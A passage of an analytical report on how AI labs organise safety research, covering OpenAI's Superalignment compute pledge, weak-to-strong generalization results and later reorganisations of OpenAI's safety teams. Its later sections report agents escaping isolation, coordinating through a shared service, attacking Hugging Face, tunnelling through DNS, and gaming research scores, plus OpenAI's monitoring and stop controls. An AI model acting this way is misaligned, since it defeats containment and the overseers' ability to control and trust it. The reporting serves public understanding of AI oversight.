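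It is less certain that general models can take over here, as they did in OpenAI's robotics work. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether coding agents could predict protein structures under a time limit. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it. They were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. For now, a lab that replaces a specialised protein team with general agents still depends on data and tools that specialists produced.

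### Meta's protein group

Meta cut a similar team before it had finished its work. The team, about a dozen scientists, had built ESMFold, which used a language model trained on protein sequences to predict protein structures. Because ESMFold did not need to look up related sequences, it was up to 60 times faster than AlphaFold, though less accurate. In November 2022 the team released an atlas of more than 600 million predicted structures, mostly of little-known proteins from soil, seawater and other environments.

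Meta disbanded the group in spring 2023, during job cuts that affected about 20,000 people. The Financial Times revealed this that August, in a report available as Today in the Markets' *Meta disbands protein-folding team in shift towards commercial AI*. Its anonymous sources said the decision showed that Meta wanted to drop blue-sky research for AI that could earn money. Yaniv Shmueli, a former manager who had worked on ESMFold, said Meta wanted research that would help its business "rather than just some curiosity projects". Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, replied that the company remained committed to exploratory research and that projects had always moved from its research lab into other parts of the business. Her description does not fit this project, though it may fit others, because Meta laid the team off as part of wider cuts and so ended the project within the company.

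The research continued at EvolutionaryScale, a startup that Alexander Rives, who had led the group, founded with a core of former colleagues. By June 2024 it had raised more than $142 million and trained a larger model, ESM3, on nearly 4 billion proteins, according to *Meta axed his AI biology research team* (Goldman, 2024). Rives was not bitter about the cut. "Meta is not a biotechnology company," he said, and he thought a new company was the right place to build bigger models. His new business gave him a reason to be gracious, but his argument is sound, because protein research is much more useful to drug companies than to Meta.

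In November 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Priscilla Chan bought the startup through their philanthropy and made Rives head of science at Biohub, the philanthropy's research institute, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025). Zuckerberg was now funding the research line that Meta had cut two years earlier. In May 2026 Rives's group released ESMFold2 with an atlas of 1.1 billion structures. According to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, Biohub says the model outperforms AlphaFold3, and anyone may use it, even commercially. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, wondered how well it would handle proteins unlike any already known, which his team had found the first version handled poorly.

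The original model is also still available. When Meta cut the team, academics worried that the company would stop paying for the atlas and for a service that ran the model on new sequences, and Meta would not promise to keep the service running. But others already had copies of the model, and the software company Wolfram still distributes one as *ESMFold-V1 Trained on UR50 Data*.

### What safety research would need for an ending this mild

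Breaking up the AlphaFold team did little damage because CASP had shown what the team achieved, DeepMind had published its methods, and other groups had the skill and the computers to continue. Meta's group had not reached a comparable goal, but its models were public and its staff found investors. Long-horizon safety research has some of these advantages, but it has no test like CASP to show what a team has achieved.

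CASP works because each protein has a definite structure that some laboratory will soon measure. Nobody can measure how an AI system behaves before it exists. Researchers can run blind tests on existing models, for example by planting a flaw in one and asking another team to find it, but success would not show that the same method will work on a much more capable system. Interpretability lacks an agreed test even for existing models, which mattered when Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. The Superalignment team's goal required other researchers to agree that it had succeeded, and they might never have agreed. Without a test, a lab that ends a safety team cannot show that the work was complete, and critics have trouble showing how much was lost.

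Safety teams do publish, so publication is a smaller problem. But outsiders need a lab's permission to repeat a safety experiment on its best unreleased model, whereas they could rebuild AlphaFold2 from public data with a moderate amount of compute.

It is harder to judge how many successors a disbanded safety team would have. More than 100 research groups enter CASP, which had been running for 24 years when DeepMind joined, and a better protein model can attract drug companies soon after its release. Universities and nonprofits also work on AI safety, but a team studying systems that may be years away has less to sell in the meantime. Fame can help make up for this. Daniel Gross, one of the lead investors in EvolutionaryScale, later started the company Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever, but most members of a disbanded safety team are less well known than Sutskever.

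## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its compute pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment team had a deadline and a promised share of the company's compute, but it had no test like the one DeepMind had for AlphaFold, whose predictions could be checked against measured proteins. The promise was worded so loosely that nobody outside OpenAI could say exactly what the company owed the team.

### The plan of July 2023

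OpenAI thought that superintelligence, AI far smarter than people, could arrive within the decade. It wanted the team to solve the core technical problems of aligning such a system by July 2027, and it expected AI to do most of the work. The team would build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up the work.

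The idea is that people can still check the work of a system about as capable as they are. Once they have aligned that system, it can help them align a more capable one, which can help with the next. The process depends on aligning the first system well, because a subtly misaligned one could propose flawed safety methods that its supervisors would accept.

To get that first system right, the team planned to have AI models help people judge answers that are hard to judge, an approach called scalable oversight. It would also study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't. It would then automate the search for bad behaviour and signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and test whether its methods detected them.

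Much of this work was already under way. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that Jan Leike's existing alignment team was training models with human feedback, training them to assist human evaluators and training them to do alignment research. Most of that team joined the new one. The deadline, the compute and Ilya Sutskever's role as co-leader were new. Leike wrote at the time that 20% was "not a small amount", and a plan that ended with automated researchers working at scale would need a lot of compute.

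### What 20% could mean

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said the company never set clear metrics for this. The team did not know whether it meant 20% a year or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

An invented example shows how much the size of the pledge depends on how it is read. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year, and its total then doubled every year. The percentages in the table are shares of OpenAI's total compute for the period.

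| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (5.3%) |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (1.3%) |
| 2% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 14% | 2 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 2 (0.5%) | 14 (1.8%) | 20 (1.3%) |
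| 20% of each year's total | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 (20%) |

The last row is one way to read the South China Morning Post's report, which dropped the words "to date" and said OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute it "has secured over the next four years". On that reading, the team would get 15 times as much compute as on the 5% reading.

A pledge based on 2023 compute also becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. If total compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, a share $s$ of the 2023 amount is $s/g^{t-1}$ of the total in year $t$, counting 2023 as year 1. With yearly doubling, 20% becomes 2.5% by year 4. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), a commentary on the departures, quotes Zack Stein-Perlman making this point. He thought the promised amount might be "quite little in 2027" and was confused that people considered it a big commitment.

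The announcement was also unclear about who would get the compute. OpenAI introduced the team in the opening lines and then promised the 20% to "this effort". Further down, it dedicated the compute to solving superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted those teams' use toward the 20% as well.

These gaps make it hard to prove that OpenAI broke its pledge. Because the pledge set no yearly amount, OpenAI could have given the team 1% of its compute in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule. But few readers in 2023 would have understood the pledge to allow that, and the team evidently did not.

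### Weak models teaching strong ones

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's best-known research, in which a small model stood in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system.

The researchers first trained the small model on a task using correct answers. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which showed what it could do with good supervision. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the fraction of the possible improvement that the large model achieved with the weak labels:

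$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student trained on weak labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct answers}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student trained on the supervisor's answers scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct answers scores 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor, including its errors, has a PGR of 0.

A student might do better than that because it learned a great deal in pre-training. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels may only need to indicate which of its abilities to use.

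The researchers tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles and on reward modelling. The largest model was pre-trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. A reward model predicts which of several answers a person would prefer, and developers use its predictions to train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Most successful change to the method |
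|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | A reward for confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size helped, especially for larger students |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on unlabelled data helped, but most of the gap remained |

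The reward for confidence encourages the student to make confident predictions even when they contradict the label. This helped most when the student was far more capable than the supervisor, and slightly hurt performance when their capabilities were close. In the chess method, a small version of the 2023 plan, the smallest model labels examples to train a slightly larger one, which then labels examples for the next. This method helped only a little on language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

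Burns and colleagues also studied how students pick up their supervisor's mistakes. In reward modelling with a wide gap between supervisor and student, the student's accuracy rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR, but finding the peak requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman model. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones.

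The experiment is easier than the real problem in at least two ways. The large model's training text contains plenty of human-level work on these tasks, while a superhuman model's training text might contain no examples of its best abilities. Future models will probably also be very good at predicting what people would say, so human errors may be easier for them to copy than the small model's errors were for the large model.

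The reward modelling result deserves more attention than the 80% because it came from the test closest to how companies align chatbots, and the method did worst there. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances. This was a useful result for five months' work, but far from a solution.

When Leike left, he credited his team with InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, and with early work on scalable oversight. Both date from 2022, before the Superalignment team existed. He also listed automated interpretability, which uses one model to explain what parts of another do. Two more papers came out in June 2024, after the team had disbanded. Leo Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4. These small networks rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active,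 readable features. Nat McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model that helps people find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT.

### From the board crisis to the dispersal

The team was in a weak position from the start, though few people knew it. Sutskever testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered removing Sam Altman for at least a year before the board acted in November 2023 (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). So when OpenAI announced the team, one of the team's leaders was already considering removing the chief executive who would have to honour the pledge.

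In a memo to the board, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. The board fired Altman, and Sutskever gave him the news. By most accounts, the staff rebelled over the next few days. Sutskever then signed a letter calling for Altman's return, which he said he did to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Altman came back, and Sutskever lost his board seat. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever never returned to work and had no part in directing the team after that November.

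Leike carried on without him. The weak-to-strong paper came out in December, but OpenAI kept refusing the team's requests for extra compute. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The team was also losing people. William Saunders resigned in February 2024. In April, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both co-written the weak-to-strong paper, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Mowshowitz thought the breach looked technical and harmless, as far as outsiders could tell.

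On May 14, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Sutskever announced his departure. Leike immediately followed with a post that read "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). That Friday, Leike explained why, and Bloomberg broke the news that OpenAI had dissolved the team (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

OpenAI told Axios that it had begun integrating the work "weeks ago", which complicates this sequence. If that is accurate, the company was already breaking up the team while Leike led it, and this may have been one of his reasons for leaving. According to Kahn, staff heard about it only after Leike had resigned. Both could be true, since managers often start a reorganisation before they announce it.

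### Leike's charge and OpenAI's reply

Besides complaining about compute, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time. He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including work on security, monitoring and the effects on society. He praised his colleagues and did not name any executives.

Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said the company was committed to doing it. A longer reply from Altman and Greg Brockman, which Mowshowitz reprints in full, cited the safety work on GPT-4 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for assessing catastrophic risks. They said OpenAI would keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales" and was willing to delay releasing a model that did not meet its safety standard.

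The compute shortage is fairly well established. Leike described it, as did Kahn's sources, and someone from the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI had often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. OpenAI's leaders could have disputed this in their replies, but neither reply mentioned the 20% pledge or the refused requests.

Dispersing the team was easier to defend. Several safety experts told The Information's Aaron Holmes that separating it from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it encouraged an us-versus-them attitude. Researchers who sit with the people training a new model can influence the model sooner. That is a reason to change where safety researchers work, but it does not justify giving them too little compute.

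### Scarcity, protection or priorities

Compute was scarce. Colin Fraser, a sceptic quoted by Mowshowitz, thought OpenAI lacked the resources to pay for basic research into what he called science fiction scenarios. Mowshowitz found this implausible for a company that could raise so much money. Even if Fraser was right, scarcity explains only why the pledge was hard to keep. OpenAI's managers still had to decide which teams went without compute, and they had publicly promised a fifth of it to superalignment. Scarcity also does not explain Leike's complaints about security and monitoring, since both depend at least as much on people and management attention as on compute.

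Sutskever's absence fits the timing better, since most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage grew worse after the board crisis. The source who said it began when the team did may also be right, if the team never had enough compute and then got less without Sutskever to defend its budget. Still, a company that intends to keep a public promise shouldn't need a cofounder to keep arguing for it.

The remaining explanation is priorities, which is the one Leike himself gave. Peter Salib made a similar case in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), describing OpenAI and its competitors as racing to build the most capable and autonomous systems they could. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, also saw a shift towards products and away from research on AGI safety. The joint reply is consistent with this, since it focused mostly on testing and deployment.

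Sutskever's statements seem to suggest otherwise. His farewell was optimistic, and in a 2025 deposition he said he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, as Calcalist reported. The farewell is poor evidence, because six months earlier he had voted to fire Altman. The deposition is better evidence, but he could have both wanted to start something new and lost influence at OpenAI.

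OpenAI's priorities probably mattered most, and Sutskever's loss of influence determined when they affected the team. It is less clear that those priorities changed. Thane Ruthenis, another commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, concluded that the whole project had been for show. That seems too strong, because OpenAI gave the team its chief scientist and most of its alignment researchers, a large commitment for publicity alone. It's more likely that the executives meant the pledge in July 2023 but had not worked out what they would have to give up to keep it. The missing metrics also suggest that they had not planned how to keep it.

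### Where the people went

Gizmodo (2024) reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, would now lead research on the risks of more powerful models. He left within three months. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists him among eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike. By Kokotajlo's count, about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained.

The weak-to-strong paper provides a narrower but more reliable count. At least seven of its 12 authors had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024, less than nine months after it appeared. Kokotajlo said some remaining Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. A spokesperson told Goldman OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". The company later formed other teams with related duties, including the mission alignment team, which Platformer reported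 had been disbanded.

The departures mattered for existing chatbots as well as for distant risks, because researchers working on AGI safety had produced some of the best methods for controlling those chatbots. Some prominent researchers would not have considered the departures much of a loss. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun argued in 2024 that AGI was decades away and that people exaggerated its threat to humanity, though progress since then makes "decades" look too long.

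Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised more than $3 billion and reached a valuation of $32 billion by the time Calcalist covered his deposition. The company is secretive, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 2023 agenda it has continued. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to work on the same problems, and Anthropic has published results from some of that agenda.

### Weak-to-strong research in 2025 and 2026

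The weak-to-strong experiment was easy for others to take up because it works with any pair of models, large or small, and needs no human labellers, and the team had published its code. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites later work that tried it on image models, multi-step reasoning and debates between models. New training methods were still appearing in July 2026, including the one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

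Theorists have worked on why a student can beat its teacher at all. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a group of results that resemble Pythagoras' theorem. In the simplest case, with everything measured as average squared distance, they show that

$$\text{student's error}\le\text{teacher's error}-\text{disagreement between student and teacher}.$$

Training selects the function that best matches the teacher's labels, out of those the student can learn. If the correct function is one of those, and so is any blend of two of them, the trained student is closer to the truth than the teacher is, and the improvement is at least as large as the disagreement between student and teacher. A student that fits its teacher perfectly does not improve on it, as in the original experiment.

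*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extended this result and worked out limits on classification tasks. The teacher has to be reasonably accurate, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. The student also has to avoid training for too long on the weak labels, which is consistent with the overfitting that Burns and colleagues saw. These theorems apply to a superhuman model only if their assumptions hold for it, and it is hard to see how its supervisors could check that.

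In 2026 Anthropic combined weak-to-strong training with the other main idea in the 2023 plan, the automated alignment researcher. Two of its human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods, using small open models, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

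The agents outperformed the people on a problem that OpenAI's team had considered central, but the agents had a score to optimise. Anthropic's researchers say in their technical report that the agents sometimes exploited the scoring in ways nobody had anticipated. The researchers think the hard part of alignment research is now designing tests that agents can improve on without gaming or overfitting them. The Decoder reported that the gains disappeared in production. A PGR of 0.97 on one pair of small models is therefore weak evidence about a larger system.

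*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 plan and takes a more practical approach. Its automated researchers, built with Claude Opus 4.8, each train a model to reduce one known failure, such as deception or flattery of the user. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples and brought its alignment scores close to those of the released model. The study measured ten failures that researchers already knew how to test for.

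## OpenAI's safety teams after Superalignment

In the 26 months after OpenAI dispersed the Superalignment team, it disbanded AGI Readiness, which advised the company, and Mission Alignment, which promoted its mission. It then either disbanded or reorganized Preparedness, which tested its models for catastrophic risks. All three teams presumably needed less compute than Superalignment and could show results sooner, which should have made them easier to keep.

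### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. OpenAI disbanded the team and absorbed it into other departments, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. The team's size and exact start date are unclear.

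When he left OpenAI, Brundage wrote that neither it nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. One reason he gave for leaving was the limits on what he could publish. His team was an advisory group built around one senior person, so OpenAI may have ended it because he left rather than because his assessment was unwelcome.

Sam Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on September 25, 2024, the day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two key researchers said they were leaving. The team lasted about 16 months, until OpenAI moved its seven members elsewhere in early 2026. Press accounts disagree about its purpose. Platformer describes a team that promoted the company's mission, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor, which suggests technical research. Platformer's description is more plausible because OpenAI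 had already moved the Superalignment researchers to other research teams. The confusion may come from "alignment", which here referred to the company's mission rather than its models' behaviour.

The disagreement affects how many safety teams OpenAI has ended. In July 2026, The Next Web listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. A month later, its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) counted Preparedness as the third and left out Mission Alignment.

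Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, held the title of chief futurist for about five months. In July 2026 he told colleagues he was leaving, after nine years of safety research at the company.

### Preparedness and its leaders

In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, OpenAI said it was setting up a team, Preparedness, to lead its work on catastrophic risks. Obsolete puts the team's start in December, when the company published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team was to assess how dangerous OpenAI's models were in these areas and plan safeguards.

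Superalignment's work was years from being useful, while Preparedness worked on models that OpenAI was about to release. Preparedness had a steady supply of results and a clear use for them, but its leaders still changed quickly.

| Head of Preparedness | Period | Next role |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor | Late 2023 to July 2024 | Research on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Self-described "intern" on an OpenAI healthcare team |
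| Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic | February to July 2026 | Work at OpenAI on AI that improves itself |

OpenAI did not announce the first two changes. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the company reassigned Mądry days before US senators wrote to Altman with safety concerns. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role there who was "empowered at all". Quiñonero Candela's move looks more innocent, since he wrote cheerfully that he was building things again, 11 years after he last contributed code.

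OpenAI seems to have had no dedicated head of Preparedness for most of the following year. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the work was now spread across several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI had also put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, whose leadership rotates each year. The company was therefore describing something close to a dispersal 16 months before the press reported one.

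The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* came out the same month and set two thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous area, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Under these rules, the Preparedness staff can measure a risk and argue about it, but they cannot stop a launch themselves.

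Having a named team also did not guarantee time for its tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's practices were still rigorous and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, broadly welcomed the new framework but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had been given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Testing only the ordinary version may not reveal what a determined person could get out of the model.

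### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving. His work had included alignment and the Preparedness evaluations. Zeff reported in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (2026) that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had written a memo placing the safety teams under Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

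Chen said the reason was coordination, because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made it harder to fit the safety work in. He told Wired that safety should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 that same week and said it showed concerning misaligned behaviour compared with its predecessors.

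The company was also preparing for a stock market listing, and commentators have inferred that it wanted a simpler structure. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* quotes an unnamed source who called the summer's departures an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. Most of the article concerns commercial executives, so it is unclear whether the source also meant the safety staff. Axios also lists the departures of Agarwal, in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, after less than a year. OpenAI lost much of its senior safety staff in about a month, and their successors had to learn their jobs while the company was releasing models faster than before.

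### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Other outlets repeated the story, including Engadget in *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process* (Dent, 2026). On August 18 a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

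The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that different senior people now lead the work on biological and cyber risks, but disagree over whether these people still form a team. The Financial Times reported that they work within existing teams. OpenAI described research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Jain. According to The Next Web, nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed at the company.

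The Financial Times's account implies a dispersal, while OpenAI's implies a change in reporting lines. The agreed facts fit a dispersal somewhat better, since OpenAI's reply named no head of Preparedness and described leaders for separate subjects. The Next Web had objected that no single team now saw the whole risk. OpenAI could answer, based on its reply, that Jain does. But she also runs the rest of the safety work, so she may have a less complete view than someone with no other job.

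### The case for each arrangement

The best argument for building safety into research is that people who work beside a model's developers can change its training data or rewards while training is still going on. A separate group often sees the model only when it is nearly finished and any serious change would delay the launch. Integration also puts expertise where the decisions are made. Judging whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon requires knowing both the biology and the model, and a small central team can't have an expert in everything.

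Colleagues can also send warnings to a central team and then forget them, and such a team can encourage the us-versus-them attitude that The Information's experts worried about with Superalignment. The Next Web notes that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for reasons like these.

Supporters of a separate team worry about conflicts of interest and about risks that span several specialties. A cyber-risk specialist may find that a model is good at hacking, while a colleague on another team finds that it ignores instructions. Each finding might look manageable alone, so somebody has to consider them together. A separate team also gives regulators, reporters and the company's own staff a named group to hold responsible if it misses something.

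Critics of the July reorganisation argue that a safety group inside research has less leverage to delay a product. Preparedness had no veto to lose, since OpenAI's leadership could already reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. But a separate team can take an objection to the top of the company before anyone responsible for the launch has settled it. Under the July arrangement, a dispute between safety and research may end with Glaese, who is responsible for both. She might settle it well and quickly, but the board might never hear of it.

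These arguments mostly concern different kinds of work. Researchers who make a model safer need to be close to its development, while people who judge whether it is safe enough need some independence from the schedule. Preparedness both designed safeguards and assessed risks, so moving the whole team closer to development would have made its assessments less independent, and moving it further away would have made its safeguards harder to design.

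### The Hugging Face break-in

The clearest test of OpenAI's safety organisation came in July 2026, when the company was evaluating its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards deliberately reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had told them to attack.

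日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI communicated through an internal service that staff used to fetch software components. Each agent was supposed to be cut off from the others, but they wrote files to the service and used it as a message board. They also reached the internet through it. The service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

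OpenAI was not monitoring that model. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The break-in came before the reported end of Preparedness, and OpenAI was already dealing with it when Wired reported Heidecke's departure on July 10, so neither change can have caused it. If anything, the break-in counts against the idea that a named risk team is enough, because estimating what dangerous models can do was a large part of Preparedness's job. It counts equally against the opposing view, because the people who worked most closely with the model should have had the best idea of its abilities, and apparently they misjudged them too.

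The break-in also combined three kinds of risk: the agents were skilled at hacking, they went beyond their instructions, and their containment was weak. A specialist in any one of these might have missed the danger of combining them, which is a fair argument for making one group responsible for all three.

OpenAI's remedy, which depended less on anyone's judgement, was to require monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring checks the model's internal activity at every token, roughly a word or part of a word, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin estimates that this adds about 20% to the compute the monitored work needs. OpenAI once promised Superalignment the same percentage, but as a share of the company's total compute. OpenAI found the compute for monitoring soon after a serious failure had shown why it was needed,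 whereas the Superalignment team never had such an incident to cite.

### Two pauses

On August 18 OpenAI said it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release and had put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the need for stronger safeguards to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. This is good evidence that OpenAI could slow down after it reorganised Preparedness. It is weaker evidence about the new structure, because the company had not said who made the decision and because a pause is easier to defend just after a break-in.

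A second pause followed in September. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent working on a training task found a gap in the domain name system (DNS) and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the job two and a half hours after that. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

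The monitoring worked well here, and most of the delay came after a person had started looking. Part of that delay may have been technical. OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. But someone still has to give the order, and staff who report to the head of a training project may hesitate to interrupt it.

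### Three firings

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust its work required. It did not say what the information was. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations of clear policies. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals were about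 safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers describe events differently, and their accounts vary. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

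In a joint letter on October 8, they denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information or acting improperly with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside evaluators less access. Achiam, who had left by then, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they liked. But 宋 reports that he thought OpenAI needed to say what kind of information could justify such a damaging step.

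Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI may have good reasons that it cannot publish, and the researchers have an incentive to present their conduct favourably. Their accounts are specific enough for OpenAI to contradict in detail. It hasn't done so, but employers often stay silent about such details for legal reasons. After the dismissals, the remaining staff will probably talk to evaluators less if they don't know which conversations would get them fired. A separate safety team would not remove that problem, because its members would still work for OpenAI. Korbak says OpenAI's own head of safety told him he had lost the company's trust.

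One fear raised in the letter has not come true so far. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside groups that would work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards. The program has procedures for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing findings. The assessors are independent in a way no internal team can be, though they still depend on OpenAI for access.

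### Robinson's resignation

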